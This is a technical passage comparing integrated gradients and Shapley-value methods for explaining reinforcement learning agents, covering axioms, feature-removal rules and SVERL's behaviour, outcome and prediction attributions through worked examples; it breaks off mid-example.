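Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how Shapley values turn into integrated gradients. They split the change in each feature into $m$ equal pieces, treat every piece as a separate player, and compute the Shapley value of this larger game. A feature's attribution is the total for its pieces. For $x_1^2 x_2$, the share of $x_1$ is $(4m-1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 with one piece, 7/12 with two and 0.65 with ten. It approaches 2/3, the integrated gradients share, as the pieces get smaller. With many small pieces, nearly every random order keeps the features at similar fractions of their total change, so the paths stay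 close to the diagonal that integrated gradients follows.

Economists have known this limit since the 1970s as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs. There, $x_i$ is the amount of a service that participant $i$ demands, $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the rule sets how much each participant pays. Integrated gradients apply the same formula to a network, with a baseline in place of zero demand.

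### Is the method unique?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients by claiming that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Later papers found counterexamples to both claims.

Sundararajan and colleagues based their claim about path methods on a theorem from cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, additional demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem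 excludes.

The counterexample uses $F = x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the observation $(1,0)$. The output is zero at both points. The path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output rises by 1 on the way across, when only $x_1$ changes, and falls by 1 on the way down, when only $x_2$ changes. The attributions are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives $x_2$ a nonzero attribution even though $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the observation.

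Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their observed values. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction, and weighted averages of them. The result extends to networks with rectified linear units if almost all the paths in the average mostly avoid points where the network is not differentiable. The single-baseline Shapley value is an average over $n!$ monotone paths, so the repaired theorem gives no reason to prefer integrated gradients to it.

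The claim that symmetry alone singles out the straight path fails because the axiom applies only to features with equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when there are such features and curved otherwise, though they admit that it is artificial and see no reason to use it in practice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix the argument by also requiring that attributions don't depend on the features' units or zero points. Every feature that changes can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives all of these features equal values at both ends. By symmetry they must stay equal along the whole path, so the path must be straight. This makes integrated gradients unique among methods that use a single monotone path.

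Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove, without assuming a path, that integrated gradients are the only baseline method for smooth functions that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change.

The single-baseline Shapley value violates this axiom for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The function has the same slope in both features everywhere, so a unit of either should get the same credit. Integrated gradients give 180 and 36, which is 36 per unit for both. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, which is 34 per unit for $x_1$ and 46 for $x_2$. If the lander's policy depended only on the sum of two features, I would find it hard to defend giving more credit per unit to the smaller one.

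But integrated gradients violate a different axiom that also seems reasonable. Demand monotonicity, one of the axioms in Sundararajan and Najmi's characterization of the single-baseline Shapley value, says that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its attribution. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to whichever feature is smaller. At $(2.9, 3)$, $x_1$ gets 2.9. At $(3.1, 3)$, it gets nothing and $x_2$ gets 3. The Shapley values barely move, from 1.45 each to 1.5 each. (Sundararajan and Najmi print unequal Shapley values for a similar example, but their own definition gives equal ones.)

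Such jumps are a practical problem for agents because their observations often change only slightly from one step to the next. The explanation could switch from one feature to another while the action stays the same. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can jump this way in networks with rectified linear units or maximum functions, but not when there is a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

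So neither method is best by every reasonable axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any method could be, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing rule has all the properties one would want.

Newer methods mostly keep the formula and change the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, once the path is fixed, the Aumann–Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, and treats the choice of path as the remaining question. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise in the attributions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows paths along a causal graph and still satisfies completeness, linearity and implementation invariance, in some cases under extra conditions. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), all methods that only replace the straight line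 with another path satisfy the original axioms, except possibly symmetry. A user therefore can't use the axioms to determine whether a path passes through inputs that make sense for a particular agent.

### What the method requires of an agent

Integrated gradients need an output with a useful gradient, such as a neural network's action probabilities, raw action scores or value estimates. Each choice of output explains something different. The method doesn't work on the chosen action itself. A target that is 1 when the main engine has the highest score and 0 otherwise is flat except for sudden jumps, so every gradient along the path is zero and so is every attribution, even when the action changes partway. Decision trees have the same problem, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method doesn't apply to ensembles of trees. Shapley values need only the outputs, so they work for all of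 these agents without access to the network's weights.

The inputs between the baseline and the observation should also make sense as observations. For the lander's position and velocity, they often do. The midpoint between a fast descent and a motionless craft at the pad is a slower descent at half the height. In a game frame with a black baseline, the intermediate inputs are darker versions of the same frame. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this an advantage over Shapley values, which require frames with some pixels black and the rest unchanged. An agent trained only at full brightness may still respond strangely to a dim frame.

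A leg indicator of 0.5 has no meaning, since a leg either touches the ground or doesn't. Suppose one policy computes $x_1 x_2$ and another computes $x_1^2 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two leg indicators. The policies behave identically in every state the lander can reach, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. When both legs are down, integrated gradients divide the credit equally for the first policy, but assign 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$ for the second. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. The single-baseline Shapley values are 1/2 each for both policies.

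Board games make the problem worse. A chess network might receive, for every square, one indicator for each type of piece. With an empty board as the baseline, the midpoint of the path is a board on which every piece is half present. If the baseline is another position, a square may hold half a knight and half a bishop. Numbering the pieces instead, with 1 for a pawn, 2 for a knight and 3 for a bishop, would be no better, because the path from a pawn to a bishop would pass through a knight. No game contains half-present pieces, so the gradients at these points depend on how the network happens to generalize to impossible boards. Removing whole pieces for Shapley values can also produce illegal positions, such as one without a king, but each square is still either empty or occupied.

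Many networks first convert categories into embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers. The output has a gradient with respect to these numbers, and adding up their attributions gives one attribution for the category. However, a point between two embeddings usually represents no category. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this for text. They use an embedding of zeros as the baseline, although it isn't a valid input, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. That reason may not hold for an agent. In chess, for example, an empty square can be decisive when it opens a line of attack, so training need not make its embedding small.

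## How should a feature be removed from what an agent observes?

Computing Shapley values for a policy requires either replacing the hidden features or changing the agent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular ways to replace features: a fixed baseline, marginal removal and conditional removal. Two other options are using a placeholder that means "unknown" and retraining the agent without the feature.

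### Placeholders and retraining

A placeholder is a special value, such as −1, that the user feeds to the network in place of the hidden feature. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent has no reason to treat this value as missing information unless its training included it. The lander's network multiplies a leg indicator of −1 by a weight, as it would any other number, and this shifts the first layer's sums in the opposite direction from a leg on the ground.

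Some environments already have a token that could replace a removed feature, but the token may also mean something else to the agent. In Beechey and colleagues' version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an "empty" token fills the unused rows of the board. The agent has learned that an empty row means it hasn't made that guess yet, so blanking out a clue describes an earlier stage of the game. Minesweeper's "unopened" token is closer to "unknown", because the agent has often had to act while a given square was still closed. But the agent can also open a closed square, so the token changes the available actions as well as the information.

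Training the agent with placeholders would teach it that they mark hidden features, but it would also produce a different agent from the one being explained. According to Beechey and colleagues, Wäldchen and colleagues tried this in 2022 and limited the number of masked features to keep learning stable. But calculating Shapley values also requires coalitions in which almost every feature is hidden, and a feature's importance may appear only in those coalitions.

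Retraining avoids artificial inputs by training a separate policy for each subset of features, which would mean 255 additional policies for the lander. Beechey and colleagues point out that learning also may not converge when the agent observes too little, and that a retrained policy solves a new problem instead of showing how the original agent would act. For example, if the original lander has a bad habit, the retrained ones may not share it.

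Their road-sign example shows how misleading this can be. At the first junction, a sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, the arrow points left, the distance is 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left. But the route to the left at the first junction was equally long, so a vehicle retrained with only the distance might learn to turn left at 10 miles. The arrow would then seem to raise the probability of turning right from 0 to 1, only because the second training run happened to settle on the other route.

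### Formulas for the three substitutes

The other three rules leave the agent unchanged. Let $s$ be the observed state, $S$ the set of known features and $\bar S$ the set of hidden ones. With a fixed baseline $s'$, the characteristic function is

$$v(S) = \pi(a \mid s_S, s'_{\bar S})$$

Marginal removal averages this over baselines drawn from the steady-state distribution $p^\pi$, which is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy:

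$$v(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi(a \mid s_S, s'_{\bar S})$$

One way to remove features is to replace their values in the current observation with those from a randomly chosen visited state, run the policy, and average the results over many draws. The replacement values fit each other because they come from the same state, but they may not fit the values of the features that were kept.

Conditional removal instead averages the policy's output over the visited states that share the known values:

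$$v(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

This rule never combines parts of two states. If the known and hidden features are independent, the two averages are equal.

Both rules must average action probabilities rather than action numbers because, as Beechey and colleagues note, adding up discrete actions is meaningless. In Lunar Lander, the left orientation engine is action 1, the main engine is 2 and the right orientation engine is 3. If a policy fires the left and right engines half the time each, its average action number is 2, which is the main engine.

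### Why the conditional average is the closest policy

Beechey and colleagues justify conditional removal with a result about imitation. Suppose that someone wants to imitate the agent but can see only the features in $S$. For each combination of known values, they must choose a single probability $g$ for action $a$. Their expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(a \mid s') - g)^2 \mid s_S\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl[\pi(a \mid s') \mid s_S\bigr] + \bigl(v(S) - g\bigr)^2$$

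where $v(S)$ is the conditional average. The variance doesn't depend on $g$, so the error is smallest when $g = v(S)$. Among all policies that use only the known features, the conditional average is therefore the closest to the original in mean squared error. The gap between the two policies shows how much the hidden features matter for reproducing the agent's behaviour.

The closest imitation may differ from what the agent would do without the information. If an agent steers left or right around an obstacle depending on a hidden feature, the average steering angle points straight at the obstacle. The imitation also weights states by how often the original agent visits them, but an agent that had lost a sensor would act differently and reach other states. Which imitation is closest also depends on the measure of error. Absolute error would favour the median over the mean, so the imitation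 of a deterministic agent would always take an action if the agent takes it in more than half of the matching states.

### The road sign under each rule

The vehicle visits (right, 10 miles) and (left, 2 miles) equally often. Suppose its policy follows the arrow and ignores the distance, and the target is the probability of turning right in the first state. The table gives each coalition's value and the resulting Shapley values.

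| Rule | Both known | Only direction known | Only distance known | Neither known | Direction's attribution | Distance's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal removal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline (left, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The removal rules give different results when only the distance is known. Under conditional removal, a distance of 10 miles identifies the first state, where the vehicle always turns right, so the value is 1. Marginal removal keeps the 10 miles but samples the arrow from either state, so the vehicle turns right half the time. Baseline removal always replaces the arrow with a left arrow, so the vehicle never turns right.

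Marginal removal averages over baselines, so each attribution is the average of the attributions from the individual baselines. A baseline of (left, 2) gives 1 to direction and 0 to distance. A baseline of (right, 10) is identical to the observation and gives 0 to both. The averages are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, as in the table.

How often the vehicle meets each sign also matters. If 90% of the states it visited were (right, 10), its probability of turning right with neither feature known would be 0.9, leaving only 0.1 to divide between the features. Conditional removal would attribute 0.05 to each, and marginal removal would attribute all 0.1 to direction. Users of the SHAP package choose the comparison data themselves, and Beechey and colleagues criticise an earlier application of Shapley values to an agent's action probabilities for not specifying which distribution was used.

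A second policy ignores the arrow and turns right at 10 miles and left at 2 miles. Marginal removal gives 0 to direction and 0.5 to distance, the reverse of the first policy's attributions. Conditional removal still gives 0.25 to each, because the two policies act identically in both visited states and conditional removal uses only those states.

The policies differ only at signs that the vehicle never sees. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of turning right at (right, 2) and $\beta$ the probability of turning right at (left, 10). For any policy that acts correctly in the two visited states, marginal removal gives

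$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + \alpha - \beta), \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - \alpha + \beta)$$

The policy that follows the arrow has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and the one that follows the distance has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. A neural network trained only on the two visited states could have any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because neither sign occurs in training. The division between direction and distance therefore depends entirely on how the network responds to signs that don't exist on its route.

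### Should an unused feature get zero?

Researchers disagree about whether the distance should get any credit when the policy ignores it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that it shouldn't. Its example is a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, where the inputs are always equal and are either 0 or 1. When both are 1, conditional removal gives each input a credit of 1/4, although changing the second input would never change the output.

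Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional removal gave those seven nonzero attributions. If developers have kept a feature out of a model's decisions, a nonzero attribution could wrongly suggest that the model still uses it.

These results are consistent with the nullity axiom because it applies to the characteristic function $v$. Under conditional removal, learning the value of a feature the model doesn't use can change $v(S)$, because that value carries information about features the model does use. Janzing and colleagues point out that the Shapley values therefore satisfy the axiom for the game defined by $v$ but not for the model, which is what users care about.

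Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers the model receives as input. Setting one input has no effect on the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging the output under this intervention gives exactly the formula for marginal removal, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world. The designers of SHAP had proposed conditional removal in theory and used marginal removal as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the right method and that attempts to "improve" it are mistaken.

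#### The objection to impossible states

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the policy on states that can't occur. Suppose a lander is on the ground and its height is hidden. If the replacement height comes from the middle of a descent, the network receives a state in which the lander is in mid-air but both legs are touching the ground. Beechey and colleagues argue that a change in the policy's output has no clear interpretation when the input isn't a valid state. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because training doesn't control what a neural network does with such inputs.

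Frye and colleagues tested how often marginal removal leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features that normally agree, up to some noise. In 1% of the points, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal removal failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level, because combining values from different points creates new outliers. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. A model that detects broken correlations is an especially hard case for marginal removal, but some agents have a similar task. If an agent brakes a vehicle whenever its sensors disagree, marginal removal will keep creating inputs that make the agent brake.

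Marginal removal can also hide a model's dependence on a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than \$50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but marginal removal now gave sex an average attribution of zero. Conditional removal gave similar attributions for both networks. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which models base their predictions on sensitive features alone. Changing how these models respond to unrealistic inputs was enough to remove all credit from those features.

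#### What each side can reply

Distinguishing features from inputs partly answers the objection about impossible states. A sign reading (left, 10) may not exist on the route, but anyone can feed those values to the network and record what it does. Such inputs may also occur if a sensor fails or someone puts up the wrong sign. Other combinations are possible but unvisited, such as a steep tilt close to the ground, which a well-trained lander never allows. The lander's response would matter if a gust of wind tilted it that way. But this argument doesn't justify averaging such cases with a craft standing in mid-air, or weighting them by how often random splicing produces them.

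Frye and colleagues reply to the objection about unused features that conditional attributions measure dependence on the information in a feature, whatever formula the model uses to obtain it. If the arrow always points right at 10 miles, a programmer can replace one feature with the other in the policy without changing anything the vehicle does. They also compared conditional removal with retraining by training 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten features, to predict whether people had used LSD. The average gains in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional attributions of a single model trained on all ten. This supports conditional removal as a measure of what information predicts the outcome, but an agent retrained on rewards wouldn't necessarily show the same agreement, as the tie at the first junction illustrates.

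Beechey and colleagues add that neural networks usually make some use of every available feature, so unused features are rare outside artificial examples. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if a network uses the distance only very slightly, marginal removal attributes almost nothing to it, while conditional removal still attributes 0.25. The larger figure would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the vehicle needs its distance reader.

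Conditional removal is suitable for finding which features identify the agent's action in the situations it normally meets, while marginal removal comes closer to finding which inputs the network responds to, provided that its outputs on unusual combinations of inputs are meaningful. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal, but SVERL works with either rule, and they stress that users must understand the assumptions behind the one they choose. The same choice arises when explaining value estimates and returns as well as actions.

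*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for how changing one feature affects the others. If changing the lander's angle would also change its velocity, the calculation includes both changes. This requires a causal model of the features. In the road-sign example, the vehicle's location determines both the arrow and the distance, and neither causes the other. Changing the arrow would not change the distance, so the causal approach gives the same attributions as marginal removal.

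#### When every observation is unique

Conditional removal also has a practical problem with continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each value in an observation is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the whole observation. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same share, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical.

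The lander's positions, velocities and angles are continuous. If none of these six values repeats in the recorded states, all six features get equal attributions, even if the policy uses only one of them. The user can treat nearby values as equal, but must then choose a tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and found that the choice affected the attributions. A learned model of the conditional distribution can also interpolate between recorded states.

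More data wouldn't always help. If a deterministic agent always starts in the same state of a deterministic environment, it repeats the same episode. A lander whose height falls steadily would then pass each height only once, so its height alone would be enough to infer its velocity, angle and next action. The equal shares would be correct under the definition, but we would learn little from them about how the policy works.

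### Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients need a baseline, which raises the same question of what counts as missing information, even though the method doesn't hide features one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal of its own and gives a model output near zero, so that the attributions describe the observation alone. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. An image of random noise would also contain no objects, but a black image may show edges more clearly.

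A neutral baseline is harder to find for a policy. The probabilities of the lander's four actions add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more at any baseline. The policy may strongly prefer one action there. If it fires the main engine with probability 0.9 at both the baseline and the observation, the attributions for that action sum to zero, and the features seem to have no overall effect. Users should therefore check what the agent does at the baseline before they interpret the attributions.

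#### The blind spot

Integrated gradients always give zero to a feature that equals its baseline value, because their formula contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Shapley values with a single baseline have the same limitation, because revealing the feature doesn't change its value.

Suppose a lander keeps its engines off with probability 1 when it is level and 0.2 when it is tilted, and nothing else affects this choice. If the baseline is also level, a level lander's angle gets no credit for keeping the engines off, even though the angle is the only reason they are off.

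#### Black frames, zero velocities and average states

A black frame is an easy baseline to choose for agents that take images as input. Dunion and Albrecht (2024), in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, used one to show which parts of a camera image influenced the policies of simulated robot arms. To reduce visual noise, they added random noise to five copies of each image and averaged the squared attributions. Squaring removes the attributions' signs, so they no longer add up to the change in output.

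With a black baseline, pixels that are already black get zero attribution. In a space game with a black background, an agent may fly ahead because the way is clear, but the empty space in front of it can't receive any credit. A black obstacle would receive none either. Inverting the game's colours and retraining the agent could shift credit from the objects to the background, even if the agent played the same way.

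For an agent that receives numbers, such as the lander, zero is a natural reference point for velocities but may be arbitrary for other features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive attributions when zero is arbitrary. A user can instead set only the velocities to zero and leave the other features as observed. The attributions then explain how the craft's motion affects the decision at its present position, and the position gets an attribution of zero by design.

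Many training programs standardise observations before the network receives them, by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that a baseline of zeros is then the average input, and objects that this ties the explanation to the dataset and gives the user no control over the reference output. A velocity input of zero can therefore mean a motionless craft for an agent trained on raw observations, but a craft falling at its average speed for an agent trained on standardised ones.

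An average state may never occur. If a lander approaches half the time from the left and half from the right, its average position is directly above the pad. Its average leg indicator might be 0.1, though the indicator is always 0 or 1, and the average frame of a Pong game contains a faint smear instead of a ball. An average baseline also gives no credit to any feature that is at its average value. If a craft is falling at its average speed, its speed gets no credit, even if that speed is why it fires the main engine.

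#### Using many baselines

Expected gradients avoid relying on a single reference by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines. For an agent, these can be states drawn from the steady-state distribution:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x')\,(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the observation and the average output over visited states. Shapley values with marginal or conditional removal add up to the same total, which makes the methods easier to compare.

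Averaging also reduces the blind spot. If the lander in the example above is level in half of the visited states and tilted in the other half, its angle gets an attribution of 0 with the level baselines and 0.8 with the tilted ones, for an average of 0.4. But positive and negative contributions can still cancel. For example, if the output is linear in a feature, the feature gets zero whenever its value equals its average.

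Although every baseline is now a real state, the points between the baseline and the observation may not be. If two Pong frames show the ball in different places, the network receives a frame with two faint balls at the midpoint between them. Expected gradients can therefore evaluate the network on impossible states, as marginal removal does, although they blend two states instead of splicing them.

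A single baseline is still useful for explaining one particular contrast. To find out why a lander has just fired its main engine, a user could choose as the baseline the last state in which it left the engine off. Any feature that hasn't changed since then gets zero attribution, which is appropriate because it can't explain the change in the agent's action. The attributions don't explain why the agent was already close to firing.

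## Should the explanation cover the agent's action, its return or its value estimate?

A user who watches a lander fire its main engine might want to know why it fired, how much its height reading helped it land, or why its value network predicts a return of 180. The same feature can get a different attribution for each question, so SVERL defines three games. Behaviour attributions divide the probability of an action among the features, outcome attributions divide the return the agent obtains, and prediction attributions divide an estimate of that return.

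### The three games

The behaviour game uses the conditional average from the previous section, so $v_{\text{behaviour}}(S)$ is the average probability of action $a$ over the visited states that match the explained state on the features in $S$.

*ReShap* (2026), a recent method for larger problems, also takes the policy's output as its target and averages over hidden features in this way.

The prediction game applies the same average to a value estimate $\hat V$:

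$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_S)\,\hat V(s')$$

The estimate can come from the agent or from an outside observer, who may use information that the agent ignores when it acts.

The outcome game changes what the agent does. In the state $s$ that the user wants to explain, the agent acts on the features in $S$ alone, and in every other state it follows its usual policy:

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_S}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad \mu_S(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} v_{\text{behaviour}}(S) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

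If this policy gives some probability to an action that isn't available in $s$, such as marking an occupied square in a board game, Beechey and colleagues set that probability to zero and rescale the others.

Hiding a lander's height therefore means different things in the prediction and outcome games. For a prediction attribution, the user averages the value estimate over landers at other heights. For an outcome attribution, the lander stays at its real height but must choose its next action without knowing that height. To get the return, the user then has to run the altered agent in the environment or a simulator, whereas the other two games need only the agent's outputs in recorded states.

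Integrated gradients have no direct counterpart to the outcome game. In the outcome game, the agent can't see the craft's height, but the craft stays where it is. Changing the height input to a value function instead evaluates the craft at a different height.

### Losing features in one state or in all of them

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the outcome game with a small grid. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column leading north to the goal, and state 1 is just west of state 2. The agent starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, then goes east from state 1 and north from states 2, 3 and 4. It never visits the grid's fifth state. Each move, including a move into a wall, gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +10. The agent spends 1/7 of its steps in state 1 and 2/7 in each state of the column.

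Suppose the agent is in state 1 and observes neither coordinate. It goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the wall to the north. It needs seven attempts on average to leave and three more moves to reach the goal, so its return is 10 − 10 = 0. If it observes only the y coordinate, it can't distinguish state 1 from state 2, and it goes east with probability 1/3. It then needs three attempts on average, so its return is 4. The x coordinate alone identifies state 1, so observing it gives a return of 6.

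| State | Neither known | Only x known | Only y known | Both known | x's attribution | y's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

In state 2, the y coordinate has a negative attribution. An agent that knows only y could also be in state 1, so it is more likely to go east into a wall than an agent that knows nothing.

These figures assume that the agent lacks the features every time it visits the explained state. If it lacked them for only one move in state 1, a mistake would lower the return by only 1, because the agent would go east on its next attempt. The attributions would then be about 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y, a ratio of about eight to one instead of two to one.

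A lander almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its outcome attributions would measure the effect of a single step taken without some of the observations. This effect may be tiny, like the average gap between the best and second-best actions in Seaquest. A lander can make up for one missed burst of thrust at the next step. The lander's height could therefore have an outcome attribution near zero throughout the descent, even if a lander that never knew its height would always crash.

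A global version of the game, from Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper, removes the features in every state:

$$v_{\text{global}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the conditional average policy, which the agent now follows for the rest of the episode. The attributions still depend on the starting state $s$, and averaging them over the steady-state distribution gives one global attribution per feature. For a grid with the same policy as the grid above, these are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

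The global version is useful for finding out which information an agent needs overall. In driving, for example, seeing a pedestrian matters a great deal in a few states, while seeing the road markings matters in nearly all of them. But an agent without some of its features can reach states that the original agent never visits. A lander that doesn't know its height may end up in a fast spin close to the ground. If no recorded state has the same values for the features the agent still observes, the conditional average is undefined, and the user has to decide what the agent does there. The local version avoids this problem if the original agent visits the explained state, because that state is then a match.

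### Where the three attributions differ

Gridworld-A, from Beechey and colleagues, has two rows of two states below the goal. States 1 and 2 are in the lower row, where y is 1, and states 3 and 4 are in the upper row. Going north is always best. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal adds 10, so the Q value of going north is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row.

Suppose a user applies Shapley values to this Q value in state 1. All four states are equally common, and the characteristic function is

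$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac{8+8+9+9}{4} = 8.5, \quad v(\{x\}) = \tfrac{8+9}{2} = 8.5, \quad v(\{y\}) = \tfrac{8+8}{2} = 8, \quad v(\{x,y\}) = 8$$

The y coordinate lowers the value by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so

$$\phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(8 - 8.5) + (8 - 8.5)\bigr] = -0.5, \qquad \phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(8.5 - 8.5) + (8 - 8)\bigr] = 0$$

The outcome attributions are zero for both coordinates because the agent goes north and obtains a return of 8 whatever it knows. The behaviour attributions are also zero, because the probability of going north is always 1. The −0.5 correctly explains the prediction, since y = 1 means that the agent is further from the goal than average, but it does not mean that knowing y made the agent perform worse.

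The reverse happens in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays X against a perfect opponent and must mark the bottom-centre square to avoid losing. Beechey and colleagues found that the opponent's two squares had the highest outcome attributions, because an agent that couldn't see them would be less likely to block. But every square had a prediction attribution of zero. The agent also plays perfectly, so every game ends in a draw, the expected return is zero in every state, and no square helps to predict it. A learned value network would probably have small errors, and its prediction attributions would reflect those errors instead of the need to block.

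In a two-letter version of Mastermind, the three sets of attributions differ at the first move. The secret code is AA, AB, BA or BB, and the agent has three guesses, with a reward of −1 for each wrong one. It always starts with AA. Beechey and colleagues report large positive behaviour attributions for the empty bottom row of the board, large negative prediction attributions for the same squares, and outcome attributions of zero for every square.

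The agent takes two guesses per game on average, and only the first is AA, so the probability of guessing AA is 1 on the empty board and averages 0.5 over all visited states. The behaviour attributions therefore sum to +0.5. The expected return is −1 at the start and −0.625 on average, so the prediction attributions sum to −0.375. The outcome attributions are zero because all four first guesses have an expected return of −1. The empty row determines which code the agent guesses, but another code would do just as well.

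If the code is AB, the agent learns from its first guess that one letter is in the right position. This clue has positive behaviour and outcome attributions at the second move because it helps the agent choose a sensible guess. But its prediction attribution is negative because it lowers the agent's expected return. It leaves two codes possible, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only BB.

Behaviour and outcome attributions can differ even when the action matters, because each behaviour attribution covers only one action. In one state of another grid, Beechey and colleagues found that x contributed more than y to the probability of the best action, but knowing x also made the worst action more likely, and x and y contributed equally to the return.

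### Were earlier uses of SHAP incorrect?

Beechey and colleagues (2023) claim that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning are "incorrect or incomplete". "Incomplete" is fair because, by their account, none of the earlier studies explained how features affected the return through the agent's behaviour.

The word "incorrect" is justified in two cases. Averaging the numbers assigned to discrete actions is meaningless, as the example of the lander's engines showed. Gridworld-A shows that it is also a mistake to read a value function's attributions as explanations of the agent's behaviour.

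But with marginal removal, SHAP attributions of a value function are valid prediction attributions, and SHAP attributions of a continuous action are valid behaviour attributions. The 2025 paper presents both as special cases of SVERL. The objection that the earlier studies assumed independent features is also open to dispute, because marginal removal has serious defenders. One of the listed studies, *Causal versus marginal Shapley values for robotic lever manipulation controlled using deep reinforcement learning* by Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, evidently considered an alternative to marginal removal.

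Many agents choose the action with the highest Q value, so the 2023 paper goes too far when it says that explanations of a value function have no relation to the agent's behaviour. The problem in Gridworld-A comes from using a single Q value as the target. If moving into a wall uses up one move, as in the grid above, going east is worth 1 less than going north in all four states. Because this difference is constant, using it as the target gives both coordinates zero, which agrees with the behaviour and outcome attributions.

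### Logits, probabilities and Q values

The raw action scores of a policy network, called logits, are tempting targets for integrated gradients because they don't flatten out as the probability approaches 1. But a single logit doesn't determine the probability of its action, as two agents with two features and two actions show:

$$\text{Agent A: } (z_1, z_2) = (x_1,\; 0) \qquad\qquad \text{Agent B: } (z_1, z_2) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$$

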